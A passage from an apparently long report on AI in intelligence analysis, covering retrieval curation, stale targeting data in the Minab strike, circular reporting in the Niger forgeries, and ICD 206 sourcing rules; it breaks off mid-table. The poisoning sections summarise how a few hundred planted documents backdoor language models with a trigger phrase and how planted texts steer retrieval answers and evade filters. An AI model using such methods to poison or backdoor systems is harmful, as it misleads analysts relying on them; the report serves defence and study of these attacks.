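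Under the guidance, an agency should also presume that it has collected information returned by a model if it doesn't already hold that information and an officer copies, saves or uses it. An analyst who asks a chatbot about an American shipping agent at the port and pastes his address into her notes has probably collected the address. This applies to public chatbots too, so it covers part of what ICD 505 exempts. The guidance doesn't authorise an agency to share with another agency a model it has tuned or augmented with information it collected. Any plan to do so needs separate legal consideration.

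The main limitation of these rules for accountability is that they cover only lawful handling. An agency could follow all of them and still search a collection that is ten years out of date.

The guidance may also have lost some of its force, because it relies on the October 2024 framework that NSPM-11 very probably withdrew, although the Attorney General's guidelines remain. In July 2026, a month after the memorandum, the U.S. Intelligence Community's public website still listed both the guidance and the framework, so the listing is weak evidence that the guidance is still fully in force.

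### Image labels and model accreditation

The agency often controls the training data for image detectors. A detector learns what a launcher looks like from pictures in which a person has drawn a box around each launcher and entered its type. The labeller's judgement then defines what counts as correct. If she has labelled fuel trucks as launchers, the detector will learn to identify fuel trucks as launchers, and a test that uses her labels will count this as correct.

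The usual protection against labelling errors is to have two people label the same images separately and send their disagreements to a specialist. If they agree on 940 of 1,000 objects, the specialist looks at the other 60. The 6% disagreement rate also gives the model owner a rough idea of how hard the task is, and therefore how sceptical to be of a vendor who claims 99% accuracy. This method doesn't catch errors that both labellers make, such as mistaking a good decoy for the real thing.

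In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, announced that it would seek bids for a data-labelling programme worth about $700 million. That year it also began a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models through a standard evaluation, so that customers don't have to rely on the developers' own figures.

Accreditation is worth having, but it is valid only for the conditions under which the model was tested. A useful certificate would list the model version, sensor type, regions and objects it covers, and would lapse when any of them changed. Accreditation also doesn't cover records outside the model. A detector may correctly outline every building at a site while a database entry that someone wrote years earlier still describes one of them as a barracks.

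### What the curator records about each document

Keeping such entries right is the curator's job. One workable method is to give every document in the retrieval collection a short catalogue entry. Here is one for the informant's report about the missile brigade:

| Field | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rule | Why this kind of document belongs | Raw reporting on the neighbour's air defences since 2020 |
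| Owner | Who must keep the entry current | The head of the air-defence team, with a named deputy |
| Source rating | How far to trust the source and the content | C3 on NATO's scale: fairly reliable source, possibly true. Second-hand |
| Dates | When it happened, when the source reported it, when someone last checked it | 2 May, 4 May, 6 May |
| Expiry | When someone must check it again | 20 May |
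| Marks | Its classification and who may read it | Secret, brigade team and reviewers only |
| Version | Which text is current | Version 2, corrects the translation in version 1 |
| Removal | What takes it out, and how | Withdrawal by the originator. Delete the text, its passages and any stored copies |

The admission rule should also say what to exclude. If the collection mixes raw reports with the agency's finished ones, the system can cite last year's judgement as though it were evidence for this year's. The rule also has to cover a document's origin, since an adversary may try to plant one.

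Many systems record only a file's upload date, so a map drawn in 2013 and scanned in 2024 looks recent. The most important date is usually when someone last confirmed that the information was still true, and it is often missing.

Expiry periods should depend on how quickly the facts change. The position of a mobile launcher may be out of date within hours, while a garrison rarely moves. But even slow changes accumulate. If 1% of the buildings in a military database changed their use each year, about 96 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong after ten years without checks (1 minus 0.99 to the tenth power is 9.6%), and they would look the same as the correct ones.

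The curator also has to decide what happens to an entry on its expiry date. Deleting old entries would destroy the history that analysts need, so an expired entry should remain searchable, with its age displayed. It shouldn't support a statement about the present until someone has rechecked it. Software can enforce this with a warning or a block. A warning is quicker to get past, and people in a hurry will ignore it. A block that a named official can lift for one entry at a time takes longer, but it leaves a record of who decided that the old information was good enough.

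Before the curator removes a document from the search, she should save a sealed copy of the collection. Otherwise, if the minister later asks why the agency missed something, nobody can establish what the system could have found at the time.

### How the search itself selects evidence

All or part of a document can fail to reach the model even when the document is in the collection and correctly dated and rated. One reason is that search programs usually split long documents into passages of a few hundred words, which are easier to match to a query and fit into the model's input. If the first page of the informant's report notes that he is repeating a colleague, and the remark about the brigade is on page three, the model may receive the remark without the caveat. The engineer can attach the source note to every passage, but someone has to think of this before the software splits the documents.

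The system gives the model only the few top-ranked passages, and ranking favours passages that resemble the question. The question "Has the brigade received orders to move?" will bring up passages about orders and movement, while a report on catering for a coastal exercise may rank fortieth even though it explains the brigade's activity. Most ranking methods also ignore a passage's age and reliability unless someone adds them as factors.

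Access limits also affect which evidence analysts see, usually for good reasons. ODNI's *Vision for the IC Information Environment* (2024), a plan for the agencies' technology, aims to give analysts as much authorised access as possible within "access control and need-to-know parameters". Two analysts can therefore ask the same question and get different answers, without either being told that anything is missing. Even a notice such as "three further reports withheld" may disclose a secret by revealing that a source exists. It is safer to alert someone who can read everything and let that person decide whether the draft needs to change. ODNI's plan also set a fiscal 2026 goal of issuing guidance so that applications in one vendor's cloud could use data held in another's. Until that works, a search may also miss a file because of where it is stored.

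AI agents add a further difficulty because they choose evidence while answering the question, after the curator has finished her work and often without the analyst seeing it. In an ordinary system the analyst writes the query. An agent given a task, such as assessing whether the brigade will move, writes its own searches, reads the results and searches again until its output meets some test of completeness. It may run nine searches about trains, fuel and radio traffic and none about exercises. The curator can still control which collections the agent can reach. Within those collections, the best record of the agent's choices is a log of every search it ran, what came back and what it opened. An analyst who knows the subject can read nine queries in a minute and see that none covers the yearly exercise.

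### A worked retrieval test

Before relying on the search tool, the curator can test it on a question for which she already knows the right documents. For example, a specialist reads a fixed set of 400 reports without the tool and marks the 12 that bear on whether the brigade will move. Eleven point to a move. In the twelfth, a railway official reports that the army has booked the wagons in both directions, as it does for its annual spring exercise.

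The system then answers the question. It returns ten reports, of which eight are relevant:

- precision is 8 out of 10, or 80%
- recall is 8 out of 12, or 67%.

The system missed four of the twelve relevant reports, including the railway official's, which was the only one that disagreed with the rest. The eight it found all agree, so the model writes that reporting consistently indicates a move. Every citation is accurate, so the analyst would not discover the omission by checking them.

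The recall figure doesn't show that the system missed the only dissenting report. The system would also have scored 67% if it had found that report and missed four of the reports that agree, but the analyst would then have read a quite different answer. This can happen without any unusual fault, since a search that picked eight of the twelve relevant reports at random would miss the dissent a third of the time. A real search may well do worse, because a report that disagrees tends to be about something else, such as return tickets.

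The curator should therefore keep a separate score for dissenting reports. Here it is zero out of one, which proves little, so she needs to test a few dozen questions with known dissents. If the score stays low, she can have the system return more passages, though more of them will be irrelevant, or run a second search for the opposite conclusion. She can also have the model owner forbid phrases such as "all reporting indicates", because the model was given ten passages and had no basis for a statement about the whole collection.

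### The strike on the school in Minab

The most serious recent case of stale data involves a target database. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

The Pentagon has published no findings. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, though the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. President Trump has said it "is possible" that old intelligence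 or a mistake by US forces explains the strike. Everything else known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters.

Their accounts agree that old data was a cause. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data, which labelled the school building as a military target. The Washington Post (2026), citing its own sources, reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. CNN and Bloomberg reached similar conclusions months later. These outlets may have shared some sources, since they were all covering the same events and inquiry, but the physical evidence is independent. The building once belonged to an adjacent base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show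 that a fence went up between them at some point from 2013 to 2016, and that the site gained public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. Even without an official report, it is safe to conclude that the record was wrong because it was out of date.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change as early as 2019. The analyst recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the old label stayed in place. Analysts were also updating mobile and more threatening sites first, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which cites CNN. That order is reasonable, but it lets records of fixed sites, such as a school that has replaced part of a base, go out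 of date.

Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, also relaying CNN, says that some Iranian records in the database were flagged as outdated and in need of review. Two of CNN's sources said that senior commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency". If that is right, the database marked records as out of date but did not block their use. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so checking each old record would have meant striking fewer targets or starting later. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that the first imagery and data on a target are "just the start" of the work.

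The evidence on AI is weaker, and reports about its role have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models had caused the error, and that new technology was unlikely to have done so. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators counted heavy reliance on AI among the causes. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff expected Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining imagery and other intelligence for planners, to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error.

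Both accounts can be true, because a person's outdated label may have caused the error and other people may have trusted software to catch it. The military did use AI in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, Central Command's commander, said publicly that it helped staff process large amounts of information and that humans made the final decision. The over-reliance on software is a reported finding that the Pentagon has neither published nor confirmed. No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school or mistook it for a barracks, and headlines that call this an AI strike go further than the articles they introduce.

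The same kind of failure happened without AI in 1999, during the Kosovo war, when the CIA used old maps and wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work but had suffered because his staff was overstretched. The military planners had assumed that the agency had checked the site. If Bloomberg's account is accurate, some military planners in 2026 made a similar assumption about a program.

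The people who maintain these records may not have learned much from Minab yet. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, found that commanders had not ordered the usual last stage of review after a strike, in which DIA analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. His sources said that Central Command had also restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers. A US official, however, told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and that the failures went back years. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These could have caught the old label in Minab only if they also had access to the tool in which the analyst had recorded the change.

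## Keeping planted, copied and machine-made material from counting as evidence

The old label on the school in Minab was once true, but other entries are misleading from the day they enter a collection, so checking their age doesn't help. An adversary may have planted a report. Several reports may repeat one claim that reached the agency by different routes, making it look independently confirmed, a problem called circular reporting. A collector may have filed text written by a language model as if somebody had observed what it describes. In all these cases, the analyst can confirm that the draft matches the cited source and still be wrong.

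### Planted documents in the training data

Data poisoning means putting harmful material into the data that a model learns from or searches. Researchers studying poisoned training data used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text to plant, so the risk seemed to shrink as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the models write gibberish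 only when the input contained a particular trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The backdoor in this study produced gibberish, which an analyst would notice at once. The team did not test whether a few hundred documents could make a model produce a chosen falsehood about a missile brigade, or whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

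The team's tuning experiments may matter more to an agency, because it chooses its own tuning examples. When the team tuned a small open model from Meta, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An agency therefore can't make a doubtful tuning set safe by adding more good reports, so the model owner has to know where the examples came from.

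### Planted documents in the retrieval collection

An attacker can poison the retrieval collection without influencing the model's training. The planted document has to get into the collection, rank high enough for the system to copy it into the model's input, and distort the answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the document can then keep affecting answers across many questions and sessions. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defences, describes a 2025 experiment in which Zou and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five planted texts per question.

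Attacks of this kind target a question that the attacker knows in advance. Having to know the question would hinder attacks on most businesses, but a state that moves missiles towards a border can guess what its neighbour's analysts will ask. Getting the planted text into a classified collection is harder, because an outsider can't normally write to one. The text has to arrive through a channel the agency has opened, such as web pages it gathers automatically, or reports from a partner service or an informant whom the other side controls.

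Engineers have built filters to catch planted passages before they reach the model, but the tests are easier than real conditions. *RAGuard* (2026) presents a layered defence, tested on collections in which 5 to 30% of the documents were poisoned. A poisoned document was among the retrieved candidates for 33 of 1,000 questions at 5%, and for 190 at 30%. The design assumes that the collection contains the correct document, which is reasonable for general-knowledge questions but often false in intelligence. If nobody has obtained the brigade's real orders, a forged order may be the best match available, and the collection may hold nothing that contradicts it.

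Somebody also has to decide how suspicious a passage must look before the filter blocks it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) addresses this difficulty in filters that run when a question is asked. A filter may rank passages well by suspicion and still have no setting that blocks the planted ones and lets the rest through. A strict setting is likely to deprive analysts of a genuine report that disagrees with all the others, because it looks odd too.

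### How far the Pravda network reaches chatbots

The best-documented suspected attempt to plant material for chatbots on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish Russian state media and friendly influencers rather than writing their own stories. The network targets 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, by a count from the American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder found that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming.

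Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They ran their tests from Manchester and Bern, giving 13 prompts to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). They attributed these cases to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material, rather than to successful grooming.

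Neither number is a general error rate. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had spread, and Alyukov and colleagues call their own audit preliminary and narrow. The claim that Russia has broadly corrupted the chatbots looks overstated on the present evidence.

The data-void explanation is not very reassuring for an intelligence service, though, because its analysts spend much of their time on obscure units and minor ports, which may have only a handful of web pages about them. Both explanations can also be true at once, since hostile states may deliberately target the voids, a concern that Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, takes from earlier research. An agency's own system is exposed to the extent that it searches the web or its curator admits web pages to the collection.

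### The forged Niger papers

Circular reporting long predates language models. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The service was widely reported to be Italy's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. One report contained the supposed verbatim text of the contract, and its detail impressed CIA and DIA analysts. The papers it was based on were forgeries. One of them mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

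In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President Bush cited the British government for the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Someone counting the support for that claim at the time could have listed five items:

| What looked like support | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Three CIA reports, October 2001 to early 2002 | One foreign service, relying on the forged papers |
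| A DIA assessment, February 2002 | The CIA's reporting from that service |
| A British government white paper, September 2002 | Disputed. Britain said it had a separate source |
| Papers that an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome, October 2002 | The forgeries themselves |
| A French official's statement that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium, November 2002 | The same forged papers |

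Four of the five had the same origin. The Americans did not learn the basis of the French assessment until 4 March 2003. Three days later, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, told the Security Council that the papers were not authentic.

The CIA could have found out months earlier that the papers were forged, but its analysts made no effort to get them from Rome because they believed they already had the text. A State Department analyst who examined the papers thought one of the stamps was suspicious, and in January 2003 he told colleagues that the agreement was probably a hoax. The Senate intelligence committee's *Niger Conclusions* criticise the CIA for not obtaining copies sooner, and both the CIA and the DIA for missing obvious problems once they had them.

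The British claim is harder to judge. According to a chronology from the Australian Parliament, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service stood by it, citing a second source that a UK parliamentary committee called independent. Britain's 2004 Butler inquiry also cited more evidence from 2002, although Carnegie Endowment (2004) notes that intelligence agencies still disagreed about the alleged sale. Britain has never published the second source, so outsiders can't tell whether it was independent.

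### Three reports, one origin

A short calculation shows how much difference independence makes. Before any reports arrive, suppose the analyst puts the chance that the brigade will move at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Three reports then say that it will. Each is four times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, she multiplies the odds by four for each independent report:

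- one report gives odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%
- two give 16 to 9, or 64%
- three give 64 to 9, or about 88%.

Now suppose all three reports go back to the same informant. Once he has spoken, the second and third would appear whether or not he was right, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at 31%. Treating the copies as independent would move the judgement from "unlikely" to "very likely" on ICD 203's scale.

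Often she won't know whether the reports share an origin. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that they do, and that a source would report the move 80% of the time if it is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. If it isn't coming, three independent sources would all report it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but one mistaken source and two copies would produce the same three reports 20% of the time. Averaging the two cases, the three reports are 65.6% likely if the claim is true and 10.4% likely if it is false, a ratio of about 6.3. The probability of the move is then about 41%, much closer to the 31% for a single report than to the 88% for three independent ones. Unresolved doubt about independence should therefore remove most of the confidence that the extra reports seemed to add.

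A planted report can be even weaker evidence than a copied one. If the neighbour would have planted the story whatever it intended to do, the report is equally likely either way, so the analyst's estimate should stay at 10%.

A summariser that counts mentions will treat the copies as confirmation. Copies resemble one another, so if one ranks near the top of a search, the others probably will too. The model then receives three passages with different report numbers and dates, and if none of them names the informant, it cannot tell that they share an origin. It is likely to write "multiple sources report", because people usually describe three agreeing reports that way. Copies also leave less room for other material. If six of the ten passages in the model's input repeat one claim, only four are left for everything else the agency knows.

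### Text with no observer behind it

Machine-written text can enter the files in ordinary ways. An informant paid per report might use a chatbot to pad out a thin one. A local news site might generate its articles with AI, or an officer might paste an AI summary into a cable without labelling it. Lawfare describes how AI systems that scrape and summarise the web pick up a false story that has spread through fringe outlets, then reinforce it in their answers. If a collector saves one of those answers as a new item, the original claim appears to have another source.

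Generated text also makes detail a less reliable sign that a report is true. The second Niger report persuaded some analysts partly because it was so specific. A language model can supply names, dates and contract clauses in seconds, and a forger using one today would probably avoid mistakes such as pairing a date with the wrong weekday.

The agency shouldn't, however, discard everything that a machine has worded. Someone who saw launchers on a train may use AI to translate his message, and software that blocked the message for its machine style would discard a true observation. It is better to ask who saw or heard the event, when, and how the account reached the agency. If nobody can identify an observer or a sensor, even by code name, collectors can use the text as a lead, but it shouldn't raise the probability that analysts assign to any claim. The same applies to the agency's own AI summaries,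 which is one more reason for the curator to keep them apart from raw reporting.

### Counting origins instead of reports

The best defence against copies is to trace each report to the person or sensor that first made the observation. The agency gives each origin a code and counts distinct codes instead of documents. If all three reports on the brigade carry the same code, the drafting system can block the phrase "multiple sources".

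Secrecy makes this difficult because services hide the identities of their informants, often from their own analysts and nearly always from each other. Before the Iraq war, the CIA gave details about some sources only to its own analysts, so analysts at other agencies had little chance of spotting an overlap. An officer with full access can compare the identities and assign codes that don't reveal them. If a partner service refuses to help even with that, the entry should be "origin unknown", and the analyst should allow for copying as in the calculation above.

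Software can help remove near-identical texts. The fullest public advice on this is in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency issued that May with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. *AI Data Security* recommends removing duplicates with methods such as fuzzy matching, which finds texts that differ only slightly, and hashing, which computes a short code from each file so that identical files get identical codes. The guidance is not binding, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages its intended readers, including federal agencies and the owners of national security systems, to review it.

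A translation or a thorough rewrite can defeat both methods, and rewriting with AI takes almost no effort. Mistaking independent reports for copies is just as much of a problem. Two railway workers who separately watched the same train may describe it in nearly the same words, and a program that deletes one account destroys real corroboration. When reports will be used as evidence, it is safer for the program to group similar ones and for a person to decide how many observations there were.

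An intelligence agency should quarantine reports from new sources. Analysts can read them in a separate collection, but the drafting system can't cite them until someone has looked into where they came from. The 2025 guidance advises against storing suspicious data at all, which makes sense for training a model, but an intelligence agency should keep a copy of a planted report well away from the drafting system. The report shows what an adversary wants the agency to believe, and sometimes which channel the adversary controls.

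Quarantine can delay an urgent warning, and a stranger who walks into an embassy occasionally does know about a planned attack. A releasing official can still send the stranger's report out early if they clearly label the source as unverified. A patient adversary can also feed the agency accurate trivia until it trusts the source, so the agency shouldn't automatically trust a source on war plans just because that source has been right about train times.

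Two other suggestions in the guidance could do harm if an agency applied them to its evidence. For data gathered from the web, the guidance suggests relying on consensus, such as trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes poisoning harder for an attacker who controls a few sites, but the Pravda network has about 150, and in a retrieval collection the same rule would favor circular reporting. The guidance also suggests adding clean training data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that much more clean data gave little protection against 250 poisoned documents.

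### What a valid signature does not prove

The guidance relies heavily on digital signatures. The signer's software computes a hash of the file and combines it with a private key, a number that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. Content credentials apply this to photographs, video and other files by attaching a signed record of where the file came from and how it was made and edited. The guidance also recommends a signed log of changes that people can add to but not rewrite, so that nobody can alter a stored report unnoticed.

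All this is useful against tampering. A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show:

- that the contents are true
- that the signer witnessed anything
- that the signer acted freely, or that nobody had stolen the key
- that a photograph shows the place its caption names, or that nobody staged the scene.

According to the guidance itself, readers can't tell from this metadata alone whether the content is "true". If the embassy in Rome had signed its copies of the Niger papers on the day they arrived, the forged contract would have passed every later signature check.

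An analyst can infer little from a missing digital signature, because most honest sources never sign anything, and an informant whose reports carried a traceable key would be in danger. A search tool that ranked signed material first would favour official publishers, and a state propaganda outlet can sign its articles as easily as anyone else.

Certificates from vendors have a similar weakness. The agencies advise buyers to consider asking for a formal statement that a model's training data contained no known compromised material. A vendor could sign that statement in good faith even if the data contained 250 poisoned documents, as long as it had not found them.

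Hashes might also have helped in 2002 by letting two services check whether they held the same digital file without showing it to each other. If the hashes matched, the services would know they were relying on the same document and should count it once. The method fails if each service made its own scan of a paper copy, because the two files will differ. Somebody then has to ask the other service where its information came from.

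## Recording where each statement came from

The other service can answer only if someone there wrote down the origin when the information arrived. That record is the start of the information's provenance, the history of who originated it, who handled it and what they changed. Provenance is easily lost. On 4 May the informant tells his case officer what a colleague said two days earlier. The case officer writes it up, a translator puts it into English, an editor shortens it, and on 6 May someone corrects a mistranslated verb and issues version 2. A model then summarises version 2 in one sentence, which the analyst pastes into her draft. Any of these steps could have changed the meaning.

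A colleague who wants to check the sentence needs to know who first supplied the information, who handled it and what each of them changed. She also needs the dates, a note on how good the source is, and a record of what the machine did. American rules cover the source and its quality thoroughly. They have covered the machine's part in detail only since late 2024, and they cover intermediate handlers mainly when a company resells data.

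### The citation that ICD 206 requires

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, better known as ICD 206, dates from January 2015. It requires a numbered endnote, called a source reference citation, whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. That part may be a judgement, an estimate, an alternative explanation or a confidence level. Each endnote has nine elements:

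| Element | What it gives the reader |
|---|---|
| Marking on the citation | How secret the endnote itself is |
| Originator | The agency, named organisation or partner country behind the information |
| Unambiguous identifier | A report number or similar label that leads to one document |
| Title | A check that the identifier led to the right document |
| Date | When the originator issued or posted it, or when the analyst read it online if the posting date is unknown |
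| Page number | Where to look, if the document has pages |
| Classification of the information used | How secret this particular fact is |
| Classification of the whole document | What clearance she needs to open it |
| Source descriptor | How good the source is and what limits it |

An analyst can leave some details out of an endnote to keep it from being classified higher than the report, as long as someone with the right access can still find the source.

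Under a separate rule, the citation should point to the "most original source" that presents the information in a form fit for analysis. For the brigade, that means the informant's report itself, not a machine summary of it or last month's assessment. But machine output can qualify when the original isn't fit for analysis. The most original record of an intercepted conversation is a recording in a language that most readers can't follow. The usable form is a transcript, and if a program produced it, the endnote cites the program's work. None of the nine elements is for the program's name, so the analyst has to put it in the source descriptor.

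The descriptor is a short narrative about whatever affects a source's quality or credibility, such as its access, motives, possible bias, age or risk of deception. For an intelligence source, analysts must derive it from the source document. If they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. This rule is a useful restraint on drafting software, because a model that shortens "he had heard from a colleague" to "a military source" has changed the descriptor without giving a reason. ICD 206 also calls for a descriptor when the information is much older than the document it appears in, as when a database printout from 2026 repeats an observation from 2013.

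Under ICD 206, a cited document's relevance should be immediately clear to a reader who opens it, or the report has to explain the connection. The directive also discourages exhaustive lists of sources and forbids optional further references that merely show how much material the analysts looked at. Both rules suit machine drafting, because a program can easily attach forty loosely related documents to a page, and a reader could mistake their number for support. A source summary statement, which the directive strongly encourages but doesn't require, is more informative than a long list. It describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and which of them meaningfully corroborate one another, so it is the natural place to say that three reports have one origin.

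ICD 206 has two gaps. It covers only the types of finished product that each agency designates, and those must come from the agency's analysts. If the CIA's first AI-generated report was raw reporting from its operations branch, as one conference attendee wrote, the directive didn't apply to it. The directive also lets an agency send out a report without full sourcing in a crisis, provided it reissues the report with citations within 30 days. An analyst can rebuild an ordinary endnote two weeks later, but she may not be able to recover what a model received and wrote during the crisis unless the software saved it.

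### What ICS 206-01 adds

In December 2024 ODNI issued a more detailed standard, ICS 206-01, for public information, commercial data and the open-source intelligence that analysts make from them. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was never public. The new version covers AI for the first time, including machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. Pangea Research explains in a guide for practitioners that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, which the analyst must describe well enough for a reader to judge how far to trust it.

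Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, a checklist on a personal blog, lists the details to record as the tool's name, its measured performance, the origin of its training data, and its version and relevant parameters. Their importance varies with the tool:

- For a machine-learning classifier, such as a program that sorts news articles by whether they concern troop movements, precision and recall on similar material say most about its reliability.
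- For computer vision, the reader also needs the confidence threshold, the score above which the program counts an object as found. A detector set at 0.5 will report more launchers than the same detector set at 0.9, and more of them will be fuel trucks.
- For generative AI, the prompt and any standing instructions matter as much as the version, because a small change in wording can produce a different summary.

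*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a company blog post by Mason, reproduces what it presents as the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI. The sample names an invented platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. Recording the prompt is helpful, but the sample alone contains nothing about quality, which a descriptor is meant to describe. A reader who entered the same prompt a month later would probably get different text and couldn't tell what the analyst had seen. The citation therefore needs the other details, and the agency needs a saved copy of the answer.

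Treating a model as a source conflicts less than it seems to with the Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation Guide*. The guide tells students that generative AI is not a valid academic source of evidence, and that they should verify its output and cite the credible sources they used. If a model summarises a newspaper article, the article is the evidence, and the analyst should read and cite it. If a detector finds six launchers in a photograph, the photograph is the evidence but the count is the detector's, so she needs to cite both until a person has counted the launchers. A factual claim that rests only on a chatbot's answer still lacks evidence, however fully she documents the prompt.

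The standard's title limits it to public and commercial material, so it is unclear whether an in-house model's summary of secret informant reports needs the same details. An agency can avoid the question by recording the same details for both. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the ODNI official in charge of open-source work, described the document as guidance and the first of several updates. Federal News Network reports that the text allows for technologies that don't fit its categories, which may include an AI agent that runs its own series of searches.

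The amount of sourcing also depends on the product. According to Pangea Research, a full analytic assessment needs citations with quality descriptors, a daily media summary needs only to identify its sources, and internal research files need no formal citations. These requirements are proportionate for human readers, but a retrieval system may draw on the internal files. A sentence from a lightly documented note can then end up in a report held to the highest sourcing standard, and by then nobody may remember where the note came from.

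### Resold data and sources that disappear

Suppose the analyst uses a commercial feed of ship positions to see whether transports are gathering at the port. The seller may have bought the signals from three other companies, removed duplicates and estimated positions where a ship's transmitter was silent. If the citation names only the seller, a reader will take an estimated position for an observed one. When the provider isn't the original source, ICS 206-01 calls for the citation to include who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and what anyone has added or changed. Sellers often treat their suppliers' identities as a trade secret. If so, the analyst should note in the descriptor that the origin is undisclosed, which is a fair reason to give the data less weight.

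The standard also calls for the most stable location available, such as the port authority's archive rather than a social media link to it. If a fast-changing source influenced the report's conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year after issuing the report. ICD 206 already had a similar rule for sources that change or disappear, and one of its examples is a chat session transcript. That phrase also fits a conversation with a chatbot, though the drafters in 2015 were presumably thinking of conversations between people.

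A year is too short for many inquiries. The Senate committee that examined the October 2002 estimate on Iraq published its findings 21 months later, in July 2004. For products with a stated time horizon, such as national estimates, ICD 206 requires agencies to keep source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter, but the minimum for ordinary reports is only one year. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* notes that agencies often keep their own products permanently, while external material may be kept for a different period. An inspector may then find a report intact but be unable to trace its endnotes to their sources. It is simpler to keep each source record for as long as the report that relies on it, unless a law requires its deletion.

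### One sentence and its record

Here is an invented example that follows ICD 206 and adds a machine record. The sentence in the report reads:

> According to an army officer who was repeating a colleague's remark, the air-defence brigade is to prepare to move.¹²

Its endnote reads:

> 12. (Secret) Human Intelligence Service. Report HR-0417, version 2. (Secret) "Air-defence brigade: instruction to prepare". 6 May 2026. Page 3. Information used: Secret. Whole document: Secret. **Source descriptor:** The source is a fairly reliable army officer who heard this from a colleague on 2 May and has not seen a written order. How the colleague knew is unclear. Version 2 corrects the translation of one verb. **Machine record:** M-2291.

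The last item leads to a separate file, which the software creates when the analyst runs the query:

| Field | Entry in M-2291 |
|---|---|
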